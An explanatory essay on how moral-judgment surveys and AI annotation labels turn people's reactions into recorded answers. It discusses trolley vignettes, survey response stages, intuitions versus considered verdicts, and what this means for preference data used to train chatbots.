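# What moral judgment surveys and AI annotation labels record

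## How a moral question becomes a recorded answer

A moral judgment survey is a questionnaire in which people read about an act and say whether it is wrong, or how wrong it is. Psychologists and experimental philosophers run these surveys to learn how people think about right and wrong. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers have used the methods of social science to put philosophical questions to ordinary people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* (2017), most of their studies concern intuitions in some way, such as the intuition that a certain act is wrong or a certain belief counts as knowledge.

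AI developers collect very similar answers. They pay annotators, people who work through items one after another, to mark whether a post is hateful or which of two chatbot replies is better, then use those marks to train and test their systems. A label is the answer a dataset holds for one item, whether it came from a single annotator or the developer combined several annotators' answers. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) points out that few AI researchers have training in data collection, and argues that survey researchers' knowledge of it would improve this data too.

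Anyone using survey responses or annotation labels has to infer what a person thought from the recorded answer. Cullen (2009), in *Survey-Driven Romanticism*, complained that many experimental philosophers skipped that step and treated people's responses as their intuitions. He pointed out that a survey response is a behaviour that may be influenced by the respondent's judgment about the case, but is also influenced by the background beliefs she uses to make sense of the story and her idea of what the researchers want.

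*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, annotators compare or rate a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the first model to score well with the second. This assumes that annotators have a preference and that the task captures it. Researchers have debated how to combine conflicting answers much more than whether each answer reflected a preference at all.

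### The common formats

Elicitation means everything a researcher does to obtain a judgment: the instructions, the question, the answer options, the payment and the setting. Most moral surveys start from a vignette, a short description of a case, and the best-known vignettes are about trolleys. Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* credits the problem to Philippa Foot and opens with a driver whose trolley rounds a bend towards five workmen on the track. In later versions, a bystander makes the choice. In the switch case, you can divert the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track beside a large man, and the only way to save the five is to push him off. His body will stop the trolley, and he will die.

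In *Moral Dilemmas and the Trolley Problem*, the psychologist Greene asks whether each act is "morally permissible" and reports that most people say yes to the switch and no to the push. New Statesman (2025) describes the same two cases for general readers and reports that most people think it is "right" to pull the lever and "wrong" to push the man. Summaries use these words interchangeably, but respondents may not.

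One of several formats for collecting a judgment on the footbridge case is a rating scale. Respondents read "Pushing the man is wrong" and mark a number from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The number records how strongly they agree or disagree, but Martin (2006) warns in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, a US Census Bureau guide, that agree–disagree items encourage people to agree whatever the content, possibly because such items state only one side.

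A forced-choice question makes the respondent pick either "permissible" or "not permissible", which presupposes that one of them is true. Somebody who thinks the answer depends on whether the man would have consented has no option that expresses this view, and as Martin notes, people rarely volunteer an answer that is not on the list.

In preference training, annotators usually compare two options. An annotator might choose the better of two chatbot replies to a question about the footbridge dilemma. Her choice only ranks the replies. She may think both show poor moral judgment and prefer one because it is shorter.

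Finally, a developer can give annotators written guidelines and ask whether each item meets them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) compares an opinion-poll question, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", with a guideline question, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The wording is similar, but an annotator who is hard to offend could answer no to the first and yes to the second about the same post.

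### From reading to answering

The standard account of how respondents answer questions comes from survey research. Tourangeau and Rasinski divided the process into four stages in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988), and kept that division in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), written with Lance Rips. Effortmark's *Book review* lists the book's headings as comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response, where response includes both fitting the judgment to an answer category and editing it.

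Comprehension is working out what the question is about, and earlier questions can affect it. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress. When neutral questions came first, 12.5% favoured the bill. When a block of questions on inflation came immediately before it, 27.5% did, apparently because respondents took it for an anti-inflation measure. With a different unfamiliar issue, the effect vanished once the wording explained the issue, which is good evidence that the earlier questions had changed how people read the item rather than their opinions.

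Changing a single word in a question can change how people answer it. Martin describes an experiment in which researchers asked some Americans whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "forbid" them. Support for free speech was more than 20 percentage points higher when the question used "forbid". Respondents may also not believe the scenario they are given. In the footbridge case, a respondent who doubts that one man's body would stop a trolley is judging a different act from the one the researcher described, because she thinks the man would be killed for only a slim chance of saving five people.

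Respondents next retrieve some, but not all, of what they believe about the subject. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe retrieval as a kind of sampling that favours whatever is most accessible. Accessibility depends on such things as how recently a person used a belief, which may have little to do with how much the belief matters to her. A respondent with a firm view may retrieve a ready-made verdict, while one who knows and cares little about the subject may base her answer on whatever is in front of her.

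In the judgment stage the respondent turns what she has retrieved into an answer. Sometimes this takes no effort: a person who retrieves the belief that abortion is murder can reject the statement "Abortion is not taking a life" at once. For harder cases Tourangeau and Rasinski borrow Norman Anderson's theory of information integration, in which a person places each consideration on a scale, gives it a weight, and combines the results by a rule such as adding or averaging. With averaging, the judgment *J* is

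*J* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

where *s* is how strongly a consideration speaks for or against the act and *w* is its weight.

A respondent's judgment depends on which considerations she retrieves from memory, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each consideration has a weight (*w*) and a score (*s*) from −10, as wrong as can be, to +10. In the footbridge case, she thinks of two considerations: five people will live (*s* = +8, *w* = 1), and she would be killing a man with her own hands (*s* = −9, *w* = 2). Her judgment is the weighted average, (8 − 18)/3, or about −3.3, so she finds the push wrong. If she also remembers the switch case, where she thought one death for five acceptable (*s* = +6, *w* = 2), the average becomes (8 − 18 + 12)/5 = +0.4. She no longer finds the push wrong, although she scores and weighs the first two considerations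 as before.

Then the respondent has to fit her judgment to the options. Under forced choice, −3.3 and −10 are both recorded as "not permissible". If an option is missing, an opinion may not be recorded at all. Martin recounts an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who were asking Americans to name the country's most important problem when a cold spell raised fears of an energy shortage. One in five of those who answered in their own words named food and energy shortages. Among those given a fixed list that left these shortages out, only one respondent mentioned them.

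In the last step, editing, respondents check their answer against what they have said before and how it will look. The answer they report may be a compromise between their judgment and those pressures. The tendency to give answers that make a person look good is called social desirability bias. For example, someone who has privately concluded that pushing is fine might still tick "wrong" to avoid seeming callous.

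In an early statement of the model in *Background Papers*, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues accepted that respondents do not always follow the steps in order and may choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question, but they held that people usually go through all four. Martin was more sceptical, noting in 2006 that little research had shown respondents actually performing the sequence. The model is safest to use as a list of points at which two people with the same opinion can end up with different recorded answers. It also explains little about respondents' motivation. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the model was still generating useful research but needed to be supplemented by the idea of satisficing, in which people settle for an answer that is good enough, and by an approach that treats the survey as a conversation.

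All this may apply to annotators too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) draws on survey findings about wording, order and satisficing to predict that the layout of an annotation task will change the labels, and tests whether this affects models trained on those labels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) observed annotators more directly, by tracking their mouse movements while they compared two replies to a prompt. Annotators re-read a reply in roughly half of all trials, most often the one they went on to choose, and rarely went back to the prompt. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, and long reading times with lower agreement. Mouse movements only show where annotators were reading, not what they were considering as they read.

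### Six questions about the footbridge

The stages describe how an answer comes about, but not what it is a report of. It may be a report of any of four mental states or acts. Someone has a *seeming* when a case strikes her as wrong or permissible, and the seeming can persist even when she believes otherwise. A *considered verdict* is the answer she settles on after reflecting on the case and the reasons for and against. A *second-order belief* is a belief about what other people believe or would answer. *Rule application* is deciding whether a case meets criteria she was given, which she can do well even if she thinks the criteria are foolish.

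Take an imaginary respondent, Marta, and put the footbridge to her in six ways.

| Question about pushing the man | Marta's answer | What she is reporting |
|---|---|---|
| How does it strike you at first? | As wrong | A seeming |
| What do you conclude after thinking it over? | It is permissible | A considered verdict |
| What would most people say? | That it is wrong | A second-order belief |
| Does it break the rule "Never kill one person to save others"? | Yes | Rule application |
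| Is it wrong? | No | Whichever state she thinks the researcher wants |
| Would you do it? | No | A prediction about her own conduct |

Marta recoils when she first reads the footbridge case. She then compares it with the switch case, finds no difference she is willing to defend, and concludes that pushing is permissible. She still recoils, and she can truthfully report that pushing strikes her as wrong while holding that it is permissible, because the report describes her reaction rather than the act. Her answer about most people is a claim about public opinion. On Greene's account of the usual response, it is correct, whether or not most people are right about pushing. Pushing also plainly breaks the rule, but that would conflict with her verdict only if she accepted the rule without exceptions.

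A respondent can consistently call pushing permissible and say that she would not do it. A permissible act is not necessarily a duty, so she can decline without contradicting her verdict, and she may also doubt that she would have the nerve. Another respondent might say that pushing is wrong but that she would do it if her daughter were one of the five.

The plain question "Is it wrong?" gives Marta the least guidance. She says no because she thinks the researcher wants her conclusion. If she had fifty vignettes to get through before lunch, she might tick "yes" to report her recoil. She might also tick "yes" if she thought the researcher wanted the normal opinion. A spreadsheet with one column for "wrong" would record her recoil and her guess about the neighbours as the same entry. Her "no" and "yes" wouldn't contradict each other, because they would answer different questions. She would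 contradict herself if, for instance, she gave both "permissible" and "wrong" as her considered verdict on the same act at the same time. Marta is made up, and only experiments can show how often real respondents' recoils, conclusions and guesses about others differ in this way.

### The word "descriptive"

The terms "descriptive" and "prescriptive" can cause confusion because they mean different things in ethics and in annotation. In ethics, descriptive work studies the moral judgments people make, while prescriptive work considers how they ought to act. Linguists draw a similar line between studying how people use language and laying down how they should. Röttger and colleagues borrowed the terms for annotation, which they call descriptive when it collects annotators' own beliefs and prescriptive when annotators apply one belief that the guidelines spell out.

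Balagopalan and colleagues, who also study labels for machine learning, call a label descriptive when it reports that a factual feature is present. "I personally feel this post is hateful" is descriptive in Röttger's sense, since it tells the researcher what the annotator believes, but not in Balagopalan's, since the annotator is judging the post rather than reporting a fact about its contents. A reader who assumes both groups use the word the same way can easily get a finding backwards.

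In *belief-survey annotation*, annotators give their own view, while in *rule-applying annotation* they say whether an item meets written criteria. A *feature label* records a fact, such as that a man pushed off a bridge did not agree to it. A *normative label* is a direct judgment that something breaks a rule or is wrong. Either kind of annotation can produce either kind of label. For example, an annotator who marks a post as hateful gives a normative label whether she uses her own judgment or a company's policy.

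### The views in dispute

Philosophers, survey researchers and computer scientists have offered different accounts of what an answer like Marta's records. The simplest is that it reports how the case seems to her. Others reply that how a case seems to hurried strangers is poor evidence about anything philosophers care about, and that only considered verdicts should count. Antti Kauppinen, whose criticism Cullen takes up, thinks researchers would need a dialogue with people to separate what they mean from the distractions of the survey setting. Cullen believes experiments can do this, and that some apparently unstable intuitions are sensible answers to the question respondents thought they were being asked.

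For annotation, Röttger and colleagues treat the developer's instructions as central because they specify whether annotators should give their own view or apply a rule. People asked for a personal judgment may also guess what others think instead. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a long line of work in psychology according to which people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient when they are asked. On that view, Marta may have had no opinion about pushing a man off a bridge until someone asked her.

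## The view that answers report how a case seems

If a respondent ticks "wrong" for the footbridge case, the simplest reading is that pushing the man seems wrong to her. Experimental philosophers have often relied on this reading, though they usually speak of "intuitions" rather than seemings. In *Experimental Philosophy and the Philosophical Tradition*, Stich and Tobia adopt a common definition of their field as the empirical study of philosophical intuitions, the factors that affect them and the mechanisms behind them.

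In their 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on experimental philosophy, Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen note that fewer people now define the field by intuitions alone. Eric Schwitzgebel, for instance, counted missing library books, rather than collecting intuitions, to test whether studying ethics makes people more ethical. He found that ethics books were more likely to be missing than other philosophy books. But when researchers ask people to read a story and tick an answer, they are still usually studying intuitions.

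Stich and Tobia define an intuition broadly, as an answer that people are ready to give almost immediately after hearing about a case, without being aware of any reasoning that led them to it. One of their examples is a moral case from Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates asks whether he ought to return weapons to a friend who left them with him while sane and wants them back when out of his mind. Socrates declares that no one would say he should, and concludes that justice cannot simply be telling the truth and paying debts. He is predicting what other people would say, and asking a few hundred of them is a sensible way to check.

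### When an answer is good evidence

An answer is better evidence of an intuition when the respondent has little else to base it on. A short vignette gives her few details to reason about. If she has never studied philosophy, she probably has no theory to defend or textbook verdict to remember. Researchers can also stop her from copying her neighbours' answers. Sytsma and his co-authors contrast a philosopher who polls his own students by a show of hands with an experimenter who has a neutral party hand out individual questionnaires.

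It also helps if the same pattern turns up in many samples. In a 2019 study by Hannikainen and colleagues, 5,268 people considered a deterministic universe, one in which earlier events fix everything that happens later. About half answered that people there have free will, and Knobe (2026) points out in *Conflicting Intuitions* that the split was much the same in every world region. This similarity is weak evidence, because people answering at random would also split evenly in every region. Stronger evidence is that participants who scored high on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to answer that determinism rules out free will, a difference that random answering would not produce.

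The evidence is even stronger when the researcher changes the story and the answers change with it. In a 2015 study of personal identity, Kevin Tobia told some participants about Phineas, a kind man who became cruel after a spike went through his head, and told others about a cruel Phineas who became kind. Participants were more inclined to agree that the man after the accident wasn't really Phineas when he had become cruel. *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath 2023) judges that most studies in the field replicate fairly well, so chance is a poor general explanation for results like this one.

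Something that changes people's answers may not change their intuitions. Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg wrote in 2007 that experimental philosophers shared the aim of studying "the nature of intuitions". In *X-Phi without Intuitions?*, Cappelen quotes their remark in the same paper that the experimental materials contain "little talk of intuitions" and mostly ask people to evaluate claims directly. Most respondents therefore face the same kind of plain question that gave Marta so little guidance.

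### Answers without intuitions

John Bengson made this point in *Experimental Attacks on Intuitions and Answers* (2013). As Horvath reports the objection, questionnaires record people's answers, which may be much weaker evidence than genuine intuitions. In a later chapter, *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry*, Bengson describes an intuition as a conscious state that presents the world to someone as being a certain way, much as perception does. She doesn't choose to have it or consciously base it on anything else she thinks. It inclines her to believe what it presents, though she may withhold judgment. Bengson distinguishes these "presentations" from seemings, but a survey researcher has the same problem with either, because a case can strike a respondent one way while she answers another.

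Some philosophers treat intuitions as beliefs. David Lewis wrote that our intuitions "are simply opinions", which, according to the entry on intuition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that having an intuition is just believing something. On that account, any sincere statement of opinion reports an intuition, and Bengson's objection is much weaker. But Marta's recoil from the push would not be an intuition, because she doesn't believe that pushing is wrong. Anyone who wants to know how cases strike people would need another word for reactions like hers.

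If Bengson is right, a respondent can answer without any intuition, by guessing, by inferring the answer from a principle or by recalling one from elsewhere. Guessing does the least harm. Suppose that a fraction *g* of respondents have no reaction and tick at random, while a fraction *p* of the rest find the act wrong. The share ticking "wrong" is then

(1 − *g*)*p* + *g*/2

If *p* is 80% and *g* is 30%, the survey records 71%. Random guessing moves every percentage towards 50%. It also shrinks the difference between two vignettes, here by 30%, but it can't create or reverse a difference as long as people guess equally often about both. So it is a bigger problem for a pollster who wants to know how many people find pushing wrong than for an experimenter like Tobia, who wants to know whether a change to the story matters.

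Inference is harder to detect. A respondent may believe that nobody should ever kill one person to save others, notice that pushing the man would do that, and tick "wrong" without having any reaction to the case. Other people who hold the principle will also tick "wrong" across repeated samples. If the researcher rewrites the vignette so that the principle no longer applies, their answers will change, as answers based on intuition might.

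Recall is a particular danger with famous cases. Magazines have covered the footbridge case, and someone who read about it last year may repeat the verdict she reached then, or the one the magazine said most people reach. Choosing respondents with no philosophical training doesn't prevent this.

The main reply to Bengson, as Horvath gives it, is that people can rarely tell whether their verdicts come from genuine intuitions. Philosophers have the same difficulty with their own verdicts, so they can't dismiss the public's answers and keep their own. This is a fair reply to philosophers who hope to do that, but it makes surveys harder to interpret. If respondents can't tell which of their answers come from intuitions, researchers can't find out just by asking them.

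### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

Cappelen denies that philosophers rely on intuitions, and concludes that experimental philosophers who criticise them for it are attacking a straw man. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, he compares the usual assumption that philosophers rely on intuitions to a claim that they tend to eat carrots while writing about thought experiments, which nobody would take seriously without evidence about what philosophers eat.

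His own evidence comes from philosophers' writing, such as Stewart Cohen's airport case. A passenger looks at his itinerary and claims to know that the flight stops in Chicago, but two travellers with an important meeting there deny that he knows it, because the itinerary could contain a misprint. Cohen considers several answers to who is right, gives reasons for and against them, and reaches his conclusion tentatively rather than announcing a snap verdict.

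Stich and Tobia reply that Cappelen can deny that philosophers use intuitions, but only because he defines intuitions so narrowly. Some of the definitions he draws on require an intuition to come from conceptual competence alone. The order in which someone reads two cases can influence her judgment, so on such a definition nobody could tell without an experiment whether a philosopher had used an intuition. But Cappelen describes his test as weak, since he looked for any of three features that most theorists of intuition mention.

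This dispute is about whether philosophers rely on intuitions, and a psychologist can study how the footbridge case strikes ordinary people even if no philosopher has ever relied on one. Cappelen's account of where verdicts come from matters more for surveys. He thinks people know a great deal that they can't readily put into words, including the norms of interpersonal behaviour, and use this knowledge when they judge cases. When asked to justify a verdict, they may offer only a weak analogy or a bit of theory. A respondent who can't explain why pushing the man is wrong might therefore be drawing on a lifetime of watching people blame and excuse one another, so her failure to give reasons would be poor evidence that she was reporting only how the case seemed to her.

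### Two intuitions in one person

Both sides of these arguments tend to assume that a respondent has at most one intuition about a case. Knobe thinks that respondents often have two conflicting intuitions, and that a separate process determines which answer they give. If respondents split evenly between two answers, they may all have the same two intuitions and differ only in which one they followed.

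Knobe's main example comes from the philosophy of law. A town plagued by loud parties bans making music at home after midnight within 50 feet of another person. A woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. She has violated the text of the rule without defeating its purpose. Knobe reports that he immediately felt both that she had violated the rule and that she hadn't. He later formed a belief about which answer was correct, but both intuitions remained.

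Flanagan and colleagues (2023) gave each participant four cases involving rules about such things as dogs in a restaurant or phones in a classroom. In two cases, someone broke the text of a rule without defeating its purpose, and in the other two, someone defeated the purpose without breaking the text. A consistent textualist would find a violation only where someone broke the text, and a consistent purposivist only where someone defeated the purpose. Knobe reanalyzed their data and found that most participants gave a mixture of both kinds of answer. Text-based answers were more common overall. Hannikainen and colleagues attribute this partly to people's wish to agree with one another about what the law means.

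People can give mixed answers without feeling torn, however. Knobe raises the possibility that a person has only one intuition about each case, which favours the text with a probability of, say, 0.65 and the purpose with a probability of 0.35. If the four cases are independent, she has a 0.65⁴ chance, or about 18%, of giving the pure textualist pattern, and a 0.35⁴ chance, or 1.5%, of giving the pure purposivist one. About 81% of such people would give a mixture. Knobe knows of no research that spells out this alternative and tests it. A simpler possibility is that a participant thinks breaking either the text or the purpose violates a rule. She would then answer "violated" all four times, which counts as two textualist answers and two purposivist ones, even though her view is consistent.

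Oisín Deery, Taylor Davis and Jasmine Carey came closer to measuring conflict directly by letting people agree with both sides of a debate about free will. Four of their statements expressed the view that deciding on the basis of my own values is enough to make me the ultimate source of my decisions. Four others expressed the opposing view, that this isn't enough unless I also had the final say about what my values were. Most participants' average ratings showed agreement with both sets, and people who agreed more strongly with one set tended to agree more strongly with the other. Knobe's hypothesis predicts this pattern. But the habit of agreeing with any statement, which Martin warned about, would also produce a positive correlation between the two sets.

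Vilius Dranseika's 2024 study avoids this problem because participants chose from a list. He used the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle in which an owner replaces a ship's planks one by one, then builds a second ship from the originals, and the question is which ship is the real Ship of Theseus. Rose and colleagues (2020) had made people in 25 samples from 22 countries choose one ship. In 13 of the samples, between 60% and 70% chose the repaired ship, and most of the remaining samples were also split. Dranseika offered four options: the repaired ship, the rebuilt ship, both or neither. Most people chose "both", and one wrote, "I completely get both sides".

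Of the three studies, this is the best evidence that forced choices hide ambivalence, but the wording probably increased the number of "both" answers. To choose just one ship, participants had to accept that it "only makes sense" to call that ship Theseus. Somebody who leaned towards the repaired ship but could see the case for the other would have had to choose "both". She might also have thought that "the same ship" has two meanings, in which case her two opinions would have been compatible. Knobe takes this possibility seriously and cites work by Almeida and colleagues in which participants tended to agree both that someone violated a rule "in a narrow sense" and that he did not "truly" violate it.

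### An even split on a moral question

Suppose that 100 people answer a forced-choice question about the footbridge and 50 of them tick "wrong". Pushing might strike 50 people only as wrong and the other 50 only as permissible. Or it might strike all 100 as both, with half of them settling on each answer. The survey results would be identical. In general, if a share *a* of respondents feel only that pushing is wrong, a share *b* feel pulled both ways, and a fraction *t* of those who are torn settle on "wrong", the share ticking "wrong" is

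*a* + *tb*

With *a* at 10%, *b* at 60% and *t* at two-thirds, this again comes to 50%.

A researcher could tell these populations apart by asking everyone separately whether pushing strikes them as at all wrong and whether it strikes them as at all permissible. If people simply disagree, 50 will say yes to each question, but if everyone is torn, all 100 will say yes to both. The researcher would also need some questions to which "yes" makes no sense, to catch people who agree with everything. Repeating the forced choice a month later would be less informative, because people who are torn might switch answers or might habitually resolve such conflicts the same way.

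Without some check of this kind, a change in the percentages is easy to misread. If everyone is torn and *t* rises from 50% to 70%, the survey will show a 20-point swing towards "wrong" even though the case strikes everyone as it did before. Knobe interprets a known gender difference in a similar way. Men are more likely than women to accept sacrificing one person to save several, and he thinks the natural explanation is that men also feel the pull against it but respond differently to the conflict. He concludes that the percentages in such studies generally have little philosophical significance, since the respondents faced the same problem as the philosophers and spent only a few seconds on it.

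Knobe's argument that moral dilemmas produce conflicting intuitions rests mostly on theories of how people judge them. In Fiery Cushman's account, one mental process values pushing the man off the bridge according to its predicted consequences, while another assigns a negative value to that kind of act regardless of its consequences. Knobe argues that if both processes finish, the respondent will have both intuitions. Adding a mechanism that stops one process as soon as the other finishes would avoid this result, but Knobe considers that ad hoc. However, the two values might also combine before the respondent has any intuition, as considerations do in Anderson's averaging model. The respondent would then have only one, rather mild intuition, even though the two processes opposed each other.

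Knobe calls the existing evidence "somewhat indirect and inconclusive", and he limits his claim to questions that philosophers have long debated. The footbridge case is included because it bears on the old dispute about whether consequences settle what is right. His claim doesn't cover whether it is wrong to torture innocent children, since nearly all philosophers agree that it is. He also expects exceptions where people differ in what they know. When Protzko and colleagues asked about two people whose brains had been swapped, less educated participants were more inclined to think that a person's obligations stay with the body, perhaps because they knew less about what the brain does.

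The results from Flanagan, Deery and Dranseika concern rule violations, free will and ships, and don't show how often people are torn about whether an act is morally wrong. A researcher who finds an even split on a moral vignette therefore has good reason to test for ambivalence, but not yet to assume it.

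## The view that only considered verdicts should count

Knobe objects that respondents spend only a few seconds on the footbridge case. If so, one remedy is to give them more time and better conditions. On this view, a researcher who wants to know what Marta thinks about pushing the man should record her considered verdict and ignore her recoil.

The view owes much to the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed testing principles of justice against people's considered judgments, which they make when the usual excuses for a mistake don't apply. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The person judging should also have the ability, opportunity and desire to get it right. In an earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls had also asked that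 the person look carefully into the facts first and not reach the judgment by consciously applying a principle.

Rawls treated these judgments as a starting point. A philosopher then adjusts principles and judgments to each other until they fit, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Marta gave up her first reaction after comparing two cases, so her considered verdict already reflects some of this adjustment.

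### What Rawls's conditions would require of a survey

To rule out haste, a researcher would have to pay respondents for their time. If a survey pays 10 cents per vignette, someone who spends ten seconds on each earns $36 an hour, while someone who spends two minutes earns $3. The researcher would also need to check that respondents had understood and believed the facts in each vignette.

Fear is harder to deal with because the vignette itself may cause it. It makes more sense to screen out respondents who were already distressed when they arrived, for example after a quarrel, than to drop everyone who reports being upset. A person who is upset by the thought of pushing a man to his death may have understood the case better than one who isn't.

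Nobody stands to gain from an answer about an imaginary trolley, but illustrators and employees of AI companies both have a stake in a question about whether it is wrong to train an image generator on artists' work without their consent. Excluding both groups would satisfy Rawls's condition, but it would also remove many of the people who know most about the subject. It would be better to report their answers separately.

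The condition about hesitation could distort the results badly. In an earlier example, 10% of respondents felt only that pushing was wrong, 30% felt only that it was permissible, and 60% were torn. When forced to choose, half of all respondents answered "wrong". If the researcher discarded everyone who was torn, that share would fall to 25%, although nobody had changed their mind.

### Surface and robust intuitions

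Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, argued that ordinary surveys can't collect the answers philosophers need. When a philosopher claims that "we would say" a person in some story has knowledge, experimenters treat this as a prediction of what most people will answer if asked. Kauppinen thinks she means that people would say so if they were competent with the concept, considered the case in sufficiently ideal conditions, and were influenced only by the meaning of the words. He calls answers that meet these conditions *robust intuitions*, and contrasts them with the *surface intuitions* that surveys collect.

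One of Kauppinen's examples is a survey by Shaun Nichols about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% of the undergraduates surveyed answered that the man really understands that it is wrong. This seems to count against the theory that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. Kauppinen would keep questioning the students. For example, he would ask whether they have convinced a friend that eating meat is wrong if the friend has no inclination at all to stop. A student who says no has given two answers that seem to conflict, and the questioner can ask her in what sense the psychopath "understands".

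The questioning is meant to find out whether the respondent has made a mistake by her own standards. Kauppinen borrows Saul Kripke's example of people who forget to carry when they add large numbers. If you point this out to such a person, she will probably correct her answer rather than insist she was doing some other operation. Kauppinen admits that a questioner may lead the respondent towards the answer he prefers. He also thinks philosophers can often do without interviews, because they have spent years using these concepts and having other people correct them.

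Kauppinen's argument is about concepts, such as what counts as making a moral judgment, and it is weaker when applied to moral verdicts. People who condemn pushing the man off the footbridge and people who condone it both know what "wrong" means, and neither group has made a careless mistake. Kauppinen expects robust intuitions to agree in central cases because people couldn't communicate without shared concepts. But people communicate well while disagreeing about the footbridge, so there is no similar reason to expect their considered verdicts to converge.

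### Defining "robust" in advance

In *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy*, Nadelhoffer and Nahmias replied in the same journal issue that experimenters can hold these dialogues too, by questioning large numbers of people in controlled conditions, then coding and comparing the answers. A philosopher who relies on conversations with friends and students has a smaller sample and a theory to defend. Nichols and Knobe had already gone back to some participants whose answers about free will seemed to conflict, and asked how they would resolve the conflict.

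Nadelhoffer and Nahmias also suggested that experimenters "go conditional", meaning that the critic specifies the conditions that make an answer worth having, and the experimenter creates those conditions and reports what people say. Otherwise, a philosopher could dismiss any unwelcome answer as insufficiently robust and end the dialogue as soon as he heard the answer he wanted.

In one case, a critic did commit himself to a prediction beforehand. Knobe had asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. Alfred Mele suspected that some people called the harm intentional only because they assumed that nobody is to blame for an unintentional act. He predicted that they would abandon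 this assumption if reminded of ordinary recklessness. To test this, experimenters first asked participants about a drunk driver. Nearly all of them blamed him for deaths he hadn't caused intentionally, but they then answered cases like the chairman's much as other participants had without the reminder.

This is good evidence against Mele's explanation. Kauppinen could still object that one reminder is not a dialogue, but he would then need to say how much dialogue is enough. He defines robust answers as those that infinitely patient respondents would give after talking to a perfect Socrates who never misled them. But in practice, people who disagree about the footbridge case are likely to disagree about which questions are misleading.

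Experimenters can't avoid such judgments entirely either. Some surveys about knowledge describe a man who has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and is right about half the time. Respondents who say he knew the result are probably using "know" to mean "felt sure", so researchers use the question as a check. Kauppinen points out that this check already assumes something about what knowledge is. In a moral survey, asking how many workmen are on the track is a neutral check. But researchers would be assuming a contested view of moral competence if they excluded anyone who judges the switch and footbridge cases differently and can't explain why.

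*A Defense of Intuitions* (Liao 2008) rejects the appeal to robust intuitions, which Liao once found attractive. He thinks that surveys with checks like the coin question collect at least minimally reflective intuitions, since respondents must have understood the distinction they are applying. He agrees that serious reflection and dialogue often help to remove the effects of partiality, strong emotion or a bad rule of thumb, but sees no reason to assume that they always make intuitions more reliable. For example, a philosopher who has defended a theory for twenty years may have trained herself to judge every case as the theory does. Horvath adds that slow, deliberate thinking has biases of its own, and cites studies in which irrelevant factors influenced more reflective people no less than others.

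### Whether reflection changes answers, and whether it should count

Defenders of considered verdicts often believe both that reflection changes people's answers and that the later answers deserve more weight. The first claim is empirical, and experimenters have tested it by slowing people down or asking for reasons. To test it properly, they need to know how individuals' answers change as well as the totals. If a share *w* of respondents first answer "wrong", a fraction *a* of them switch away, and a fraction *b* of the others switch to "wrong", the new share is

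*w*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)*b*

Suppose 60% of respondents give a certain verdict at first (*w*), and after reflection one-third of them drop it (*a*) while one-half of the others adopt it (*b*). The share giving that verdict is still 60%, even though 40% of respondents have changed their answers. If hardly anyone switches, the quick survey was good enough for that question, and Kauppinen would accept its results as robust.

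The second claim is normative, and counting how many people change their answers can't settle it. A new answer is plausibly better if the respondent had misread the case or was relying on an assumption she now rejects. That is harder to argue if she has only thought of a cleverer defence of one side. Liao gives a case that reflection may not settle. A tsunami is about to cover two islands, one with one person and the other with two, and you can reach only one island. Some people think you should save the two, while others think you may go to either. Both groups can have the same facts and no obvious bias. Liao would let each side keep its intuition, with some scepticism, until somebody finds a better argument.

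Another reason to give considered verdicts weight is that a person who has heard the objections and kept her view is prepared to stand by it. That matters if someone else is going to act on her answer, even if considered verdicts are no more accurate.

### From one click to a deliberated judgment

Suppose an AI company wants public input on whether its companion chatbot should tell parents when a fifteen-year-old confides that she has been skipping meals. It could show people two replies and ask them to click the better one. A person might click after four seconds because one reply sounds kinder, without considering what happens when the parents find out.

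Alternatively, the company could hold a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read briefing materials, discuss the issue in moderated groups, question experts and then answer again. Their final answers are much closer to considered verdicts than the clicks are, but participants reach them by learning from the briefings, the experts and one another as well as by reflecting.

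Suppose support for telling the parents falls from 70% to 45% over a weekend of this kind. Participants may have thought harder about a teenager's need for someone to confide in. They may also have learned that the chatbot often mistakes jokes for confessions. A speaker may have persuaded them, either with a reason they hadn't considered or by speaking well. Some who still wanted to tell the parents may have given in because they were outnumbered at their table.

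The company could separate some of these effects by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group would think about the question alone overnight, another would read the briefing alone, and the third would read the briefing and then discuss it. Comparing the first two groups would show what the briefing added, and comparing the second and third would show what discussion added. Secret ballots at the end would reduce the pressure to agree. If tables with the same briefing still reached very different verdicts, the company would have reason to suspect that the outcome depended on who sat at them.

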